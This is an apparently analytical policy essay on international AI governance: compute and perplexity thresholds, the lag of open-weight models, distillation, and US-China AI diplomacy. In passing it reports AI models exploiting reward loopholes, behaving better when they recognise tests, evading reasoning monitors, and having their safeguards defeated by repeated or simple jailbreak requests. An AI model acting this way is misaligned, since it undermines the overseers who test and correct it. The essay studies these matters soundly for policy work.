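The dollar figure is narrower than many readers assumed. According to DeepSeek's report, it covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The figure is based on the price of renting chips, so it is useful only to a developer who can rent them. V3 trained on a cluster of 2,048 chips, and buying that many H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give would cost about $64 million, more than eleven times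 the headline figure.

So $5.6 million would not have been enough to create another DeepSeek. It is a better guide to what a competent team would have to spend on compute to repeat the run once DeepSeek had published its methods. Later developers can reduce their costs further through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Why the frontier stays expensive

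Training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, yet leading companies spend more on training each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain how both can happen. In their framework, a developer invests i dollars to buy a compute budget, b = fₕ(i), whose size depends on the hardware available. Training with that compute produces performance p = fₐ(b), which depends on the algorithms used. Hardware and algorithms improve over time, so a developer can get better performance for the same money or the same performance for less.

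They call the second result the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Dollar costs fall faster than the FLOP requirement because the price-performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years. If a training run costs $100 million today and g = 3, then after 4.2 years an equally capable model needs a hundredth of the compute, each FLOP costs about 4.3 times less, and the run costs roughly $230,000.

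The performance effect improves the model that every developer, including the leader, can train on a given budget. Suppose a leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁴. After 4.2 years, the follower can match the leader's old model. But the leader, with the same budget, can now train a model that would once have needed 10²⁸ FLOP, so the follower is still behind by a factor of 100. Both effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which described them for training data instead of compute.

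Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to widen the gap further by investing more and by keeping some of their improvements secret. Spending has followed that pattern. In You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The main exception is tasks where performance has a ceiling. Once a model recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, extra compute can barely improve it, and smaller developers catch up.

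Some dangerous capabilities may have such a ceiling. If a model can already guide someone through every step of making a particular weapon, a rival's better model doesn't make the first one safer. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers could use their advantage for defence, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them, but they think biotechnology may favour the attacker too strongly for this to work.

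On this account, large investors will usually be the first to encounter a new dangerous capability, and many others will be able to reproduce it later. This supports using compute to decide whom to monitor for new dangers, but not using a fixed threshold to contain known ones. Even for monitoring, a developer's total spending on compute would be a better guide than the size of its largest training run, because so much of the leaders' compute now goes into other work.

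### Reasoning and the price of use

Training compute was a better guide to how dangerous a model was when models did roughly the same amount of work on every question. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it reaches a good result.

A training compute threshold can count reinforcement learning but not the inference used to generate long answers, because that happens after training ends and the user decides how many answers to pay for. On many benchmarks, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%, though on others the gains level off earlier. Two people with the same weights can therefore have access to quite different capabilities, depending on their budgets.

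Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At g = 3, that equals 2.1 years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of many benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the speedup, but no jump in the size of the largest training runs explains it better.

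The price of using a model is falling even faster than the cost of training one, and people easily confuse the two. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely by task, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of a 24.5-fold annual fall on one mathematics benchmark and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

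Prices can fall because chips run models more efficiently or because competition cuts profits, but neither reduces the number of operations in a training run. Putting 13 into the erosion formula would imply that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP will need only 10²⁴ after 1.8 years, while the evidence on training suggests that this drop will take more than four years.

Falling prices do matter to an agency for another reason: they could let many more people get dangerous help from a model, even if no training run crosses a threshold. Suppose raising a model's score on some dangerous task from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference, so only a rich user can afford the higher score today. If prices fall 13-fold a year, then after the same 1.8 years the higher score will cost what the lower one costs now.

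### Perplexity as a replacement

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggested measuring the model instead of the training run. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman endorsed the idea of common limits.

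Perplexity is another way to express the loss in the scaling law. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it typically assigns a probability of one in eight to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 8, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

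A limit based on perplexity would appeal to an agency because efficiency gains in pretraining don't loosen it. When a developer learns to reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the FLOP count falls but the perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a staff member at the evaluation organisation METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute. Perplexity also still has room to fall after benchmarks have become useless because models get nearly everything right.

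Pachocki also released OpenAI's measurements, and Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
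|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in between came from other sources.

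In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much this matters. The paper uses 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 to estimate how a model's capability score depends on its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially once a cap gives companies more reason to improve models in other ways. A limit on perplexity would therefore still loosen over time, though more slowly than a limit on FLOP.

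Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their perplexity look worse with almost no downside. They might change how they finish pretraining, or train the model for a slightly different objective. Customers wouldn't complain, because perplexity isn't what they pay for. Making a product look weaker on capability tests is riskier, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to words containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to notice tricks that crude, but think it may be unclear whether some subtler changes count as cheating.

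The third objection is that capping pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the more dangerous stage. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. When the reward in an environment has a loophole, more training teaches the model to exploit it. Kaplan also published misbehaviour scores for four models that went through this stage together. They fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2, which suggests that stronger pretraining makes a model easier to align. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would.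 OpenAI has found that stronger pretraining also carries a danger, because as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out reasoning that a monitor could read.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit as a start. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit prevented anyone from using them. If the limit ended, a company broke it, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities could jump. A FLOP limit has much the same problem, since g keeps compounding whether or not anyone is allowed to train a large model.

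Losses reported by different companies are also not directly comparable. Claude 1, released in March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's measure, while the far stronger GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761 on OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily assemble a common test set. The relation between loss and capability also changes over time. According to METR's analysis, which 机器之心 summarises, OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026, without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

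Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the capabilities of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would indicate danger far better than a count of operations does, but they would require much more cooperation from developers. An agency can estimate the most FLOP a developer could have used by counting its chips. To measure perplexity or test for evasion, its staff would need to use the model, often before release.

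## Premise four: advanced capabilities spread slowly

Testing a model before release protects people only until somebody else can offer the same capability untested. The diffusion premise is that this takes long enough for an agency to act first. "Diffusion" covers at least four processes, however, and they run at very different speeds:

- Matching is the time until a rival developer has a model as capable as the leader's.
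- Release is the time until anyone can download a model with that capability.
- Cheap hardware is the time until such a model runs on equipment that an ordinary buyer can afford.
- Adoption is the time until businesses, hospitals, armies and everyone else put the capability to use.

The best-known argument for slow diffusion is about adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations must change how they work before they benefit from it. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings. This may well be right about AI, but slow adoption would do little to help an agency prevent misuse. A criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's computers needs only one working copy of a capable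 model and doesn't need anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise, and in the same essay they doubt that governments can keep AI in a few hands and recommend making society more resilient instead.

### How long each step takes

The leading companies match one another quickly. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports ratings based on people's votes between competing answers. In March 2026, only 22 points separated Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. As in chess, a 22-point lead is small, and means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic and would still have won about 39% of their contests. These votes measure which answers people like, and probably understate the differences on hard technical work. Using a broader index of capabilities, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average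 of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time taken to match a closed model and the time taken to release the weights as a single lag. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first public availability of a closed model with an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. The scores came from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

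Moonshot took much longer to match Fable 5.1 than to release the weights of its own model. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days later, on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and published the weights 12 days after that, on 4 November. It planned a similarly short gap for the previous model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. If an agency first hears of such a model when it goes on sale, it has less than two weeks to test it before anyone can download it.

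The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combines results from several hacking and security tests into one score. By this measure, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which makes it six to seven months behind. The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

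Advanced capabilities take longer still to reach cheap hardware. In its latest estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI said that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. For example, an Alibaba model with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on a general index, less than eight months after OpenAI's o1 had scored 52. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

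The estimate is over a year old, and the strongest open-weight models are now far too big for one card. K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights fill 1.5 terabytes, which is the memory of 47 such gaming cards or 19 H100s. That is three more H100s than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored. Users can rent the hardware instead, but an agency can then question its owner, so cheap hardware matters most to users who want to hide what they are doing.

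### Why the measures disagree

Researchers have estimated quite different lags for the same model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in June 2026, and at least three groups compared it with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a second comparison. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a third, using a general index from Artificial Analysis.

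| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it equalled | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |

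The length of the task explains some of the spread. AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code. In the long ones, the model has to carry out a whole attack. One simulates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but stalled earlier on this network. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or just lost track of a long plan.

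Developers can also prepare for a test they have seen, which can make the lag of open models look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. An agency should give the private results more weight, since a dangerous task in the real world won't resemble a public benchmark.

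The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but 93 days behind a month later, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A lag in time also doesn't measure how far an open model's score is below the leader's. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, only 3.4 months after a closed model had done so, but the best closed model by then scored 60. An agency can use the time to match a score to see how long a given capability stays exclusive, but the gap in scores matters more to governments that want to stay ahead.

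Comparisons over several years are also difficult because questions that separate today's models are too hard for older ones. SemiAnalysis therefore compared models on the benchmarks of their own time. On those benchmarks, DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

The lag shows no clear trend. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in mid-2026. The general lag grew slightly over a similar period. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months for January to May 2026. Several of the major open-weight models that Raschka examined were roughly two to six months behind at release, from Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 to Ergo in December 2026. The lag has been short for more than two years, but it hasn't disappeared.

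### The models missing from the comparison

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model becomes known to outsiders. The developer had the capability earlier, so the true lag is longer. By Kaplan's figures, Anthropic's internal model from September was already stronger than the best one on sale in early December, so a capability could exist inside Anthropic for at least two months without appearing in any public comparison. If that delay is typical, an open-weight lag measured at three months is actually five or more.

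The extra months help an agency only if it knows about the internal model. Otherwise it learns of the new capability when everyone else does, and has only the short public lag in which to act.

Secret models can also shorten the lag without anyone noticing. A Chinese developer or state laboratory might match an American model long before it publishes anything. Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security ministry. The public record therefore gives only an upper limit on how long a rival needs to catch up.

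### Distillation

Developers behind the frontier keep up partly by learning from the leading models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. This saves compute because the weaker model no longer has to find good answers by trial and error. The developer also needs only the text that any customer receives, not the stronger model's weights.

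DeepSeek openly demonstrated the effect of distillation in January 2025, using its own R1 as the stronger model. Alibaba's version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had scored 47% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A model of the same family and size that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62%, in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, had scored 60%. Distillation speeds up two of the four processes because it helps rivals match the leaders and moves capabilities into models small enough to run on a gaming card.

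On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

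In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's success. The company said the improvement came mainly from original changes to the model's architecture, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 sees K3.1 Pro as further evidence for this account, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

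That evidence is weaker than it looks. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with additional training, and a company could do such training with answers it had collected before the defences were in place. New architecture doesn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can use both. But the American account isn't settled. Reuters quoted one unnamed US official who called distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Amodei, who has a strong incentive to emphasise distillation, wrote that it could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them.

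If followers depend heavily on distillation, leading companies could lengthen the lag by watching for suspicious accounts or keeping their best models in-house, and an agency could require them to do so. Closing accounts will gain little time if followers depend mostly on their own research.

### After the weights are out

An agency loses nearly all its influence over a model once the developer publishes the weights. American restrictions could make Anthropic suspend two closed models in the summer of 2026, but no government could have suspended K3.1 Pro after Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, because every copy works without Moonshot. AISI points out that the developer also can no longer repair a safeguard that proves weak.

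Inspection doesn't help much either. The IAEA's audits work because uranium taken from one place is missing there, but copying a file leaves the original intact, so an audit would find nothing missing. An agency, like anyone else, can download a published model and test what it can do, but there is no list of the people who have copies and no way to see what they ask it.

The remaining safeguards are those a developer trains into the model, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. AISI found that these barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

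According to Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, to complete safety work. It published them in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) then tested the model and report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding fits what AISI and SaferAI saw in earlier Chinese models.

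A mistake about an open-weight model is therefore permanent, unlike one about a closed model. To prevent harm from an open-weight model, an agency would have to act during training or in the short interval between training and publication.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

A public argument began in July 2026 over whether anyone should restrict these releases. Reports suggested that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

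According to Amodei's reply, the letter argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. The letter also said that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban and agreed with much of the letter. Amodei wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and that a ban on American companies would mostly fail to reach people planning attacks, who are seldom legitimate American businesses. Besides chip controls and action against distillation, Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. To be effective, the tests would have to be global and include even the Chinese government.

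The main disagreement was over whether open models help defenders more than attackers. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines, so no confidential data leaves the building. It can also adapt the model to its own software, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs the weights. Amodei's main counterexample came from biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei thought attackers were at least as likely as defenders to gain more, and wanted testing to settle the question.

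Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act, which differs from field to field. Software should favour defenders, since a company can send a repair to millions of computers within days. But Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. If a user loaded a malicious page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Mozilla could shorten this delay by shipping fixes sooner, but no comparable remedy exists for a new biological virus.

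In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is the best evidence that misuse, like ordinary adoption, takes time. However, victims may not know which model an attacker used, and a month is a short period to judge from.

After a wave of severe software flaws later that month, Lambert (2026) reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and saw the wave as the moment when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise. It isn't clear that open weights were responsible. Security researchers found the best-known flaws, in the programming language PHP, by auditing it with closed models from OpenAI and Google, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

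Some supporters of open weights worry more about concentrated power than about security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Gold took this furthest in *An open letter to Dario* (September 2026), proposing a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold expects any other regulation to end up protecting the largest companies, and thinks this one would slow the frontier down. The law would also eliminate the delay between a model's public release and the availability of an equally good open one. An agency could then get advance warning only from models that companies had not yet released.

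### The agency's own timetable

The IAEA is the usual model for an inspectorate, and governments took a long time to build it. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Its statute took effect on 29 July 1957, nearly 44 months later. Even then the agency could inspect only the facilities and materials that states agreed to place under its safeguards. Most states accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in March 1970.

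If governments had taken up OpenAI's May 2023 proposal at the same pace, the new agency would open in January 2027 and gain full inspection powers in August 2039. The leading model at the time of the proposal was GPT-4. By June 2024, two and a half years before the agency would open, Google had published a model that was small enough to run on a gaming graphics card and beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on two of Epoch AI's measures.

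Nuclear weapons spread slowly enough for such delays to be tolerable. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb, even with the help of spies, and by 1970 only five states had tested one. The IAEA therefore opened early enough for almost every state except those five. If the public lagged the leading AI developers by four months, about eleven generations of AI capability would reach the public in the time an agency like the IAEA took to go from proposal to opening.

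But governments have to found an agency only once. After that, its success depends on how quickly it can notice a new capability and respond. The IAEA sets its inspection goals by how fast a state could turn different materials into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of a significant amount of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work. An AI agency could plan in the same way. Its staff would need permission in advance to test a model, warn governments and perhaps delay a release, because negotiating each decision with member states would take longer than the lag.

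### What a few months' warning can buy

Events in 2026 tested how much anyone can do with a short lead. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to trusted defenders, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos. According to Blanco, it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos.

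The defenders found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. By November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The warning was real and the defenders used it well to find flaws, but most of the repairs in that ledger took longer than the lag, and software is one of the easier things to repair.

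A persistent lag of a few months gives governments time to alert hospitals and banks, and companies time to fix their most important systems, but it isn't long enough to negotiate a treaty, stockpile a vaccine or replace old equipment in power stations. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes one such alert. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand called on organisations to prepare, apparently because they no longer believed that governments could keep these capabilities from malicious users.

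A stable lag at least allows forecasts. If it stays between three and seven months, anyone will be able to download models as capable as the closed ones on sale in December 2026 by some point between about March and July 2027. An agency that also saw unreleased models could look a little further ahead and start on the slow work earlier. AISI warned in July that the followers' past record did not guarantee that they would reproduce the big jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close within weeks, so it would be safer to plan for followers to catch up.

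The lag might persist because leading companies keep finding new things that only their models can do, which earns them the money to build the next model. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up". The lag lasts only while the leaders keep advancing. If an agency made the strongest developers pause and left the others free, the others would catch up within months, or somewhat later if the lack of a stronger model to distil slowed them down. The agency could then no longer see in advance which capabilities were about to spread. A pause that bound only American companies would therefore use up the warning time it was meant to create, unless Chinese developers stopped as well.

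## Premise five: the United States and China will both join

A pause that covered both American and Chinese developers would need orders from both governments, as would most of what a strong agency does. The buy-in premise is that Washington and Beijing will both accept the agency's rules in time, but "accept" could mean anything from sending a diplomat to a conference to letting foreigners walk through data centres.

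### Five degrees of joining

Buy-in is easier to judge as a ladder with five rungs:

1. Talking: officials meet and compare their views of the risks.
2. Reporting incidents: each government tells the other when an AI system has caused serious harm, or nearly has.
3. Sharing standards: both governments use the same definitions and tests to decide which models are dangerous.
4. Admitting inspectors: outsiders may check what a country's developers and data centres are doing.
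5. Accepting limits: a government forbids its developers to do something they are able and eager to do.

Countries give up more at each level of cooperation. Talks require little more than travel, while reporting an incident reveals a weakness. Shared standards restrict what a country can put in its own laws, inspectors see commercial and military secrets, and accepting a limit means giving up some power.

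| Agency design | Lowest rung at which it can work | What it needs from Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Talking | Experts and some information |
| Standards body that audits regulators | Sharing standards, plus mild inspection | Access to government offices |
| Inspectorate | Admitting inspectors | Access to data centres and developers |
| Joint laboratory with a monopoly | Accepting limits | A ban on rival projects at home |

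The inspectorate would need the top rung as well if it could stop a training run instead of only reporting it.

### Talks and refusals, 2023 to 2025

The United States and China first reached the lowest level of cooperation on AI at Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023. They signed a nonbinding declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm.

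American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two governments gave up almost nothing in the Lima statement, because neither was known to want a machine to launch its missiles. The statement also included no means of checking compliance. It looks like a limit, which would put it on the top rung, but it is better evidence that the two leaders could agree on a sentence about AI than that they would accept a rule that required sacrifices.

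The United States then became less willing to join. In February 2025 China signed the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, but the United States didn't. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. While that policy lasts, it rules out the upper rungs but not bilateral deals, which diplomats turned to next.

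### A global organisation based in Shanghai

China has meanwhile been setting up its own institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended. The organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

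Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and governance, and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China's foreign ministry had earlier presented the proposal as a response to the hopes of the Global South and a way to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI. These aims are much closer to those of the Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues described as a way to spread access, than to those of an inspectorate. They include neither inspections of laboratories nor limits on training.

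Twenty-nine signatures are still an achievement, since most proposals for an AI agency have none. But the number of members matters less than whether they include the countries that train frontier models. American membership would be hard to reconcile with what Kratsios had said at the UN. The organisation may even make a joint agency harder to create if the US government comes to see international AI governance as a Chinese project. China could also use the organisation to set standards that Chinese companies then export. In that case it would have members but would not give anyone assurance about Chinese laboratories.

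### The September 2026 deal

Donald Trump and Xi created a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and AI diplomacy has since run alongside trade diplomacy. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer for eight hours in New York, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the AI part of these trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on the subject under that mechanism.

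Trump received Xi at the White House four days later. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left the technology competition unresolved. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

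The channel is the first step onto the second rung, at least on paper. The White House did not define an "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Nearly two months later, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

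Huxiu cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 306 cases in July 2026 alone in which AI systems slipped out of control. That is about ten a day, so a channel between the United States and China that carried every case would soon be too cluttered to be useful. The United States proposed covering only incidents that threaten national security. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagree about who decides whether an incident qualifies, and China wants the same rule to bind both of them.

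The channel might be used for incidents like one in the spring of 2026, when an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. Huxiu's commentary infers that the incident led to the channel, but neither government has linked them, and officials would have been preparing for the summit for weeks.

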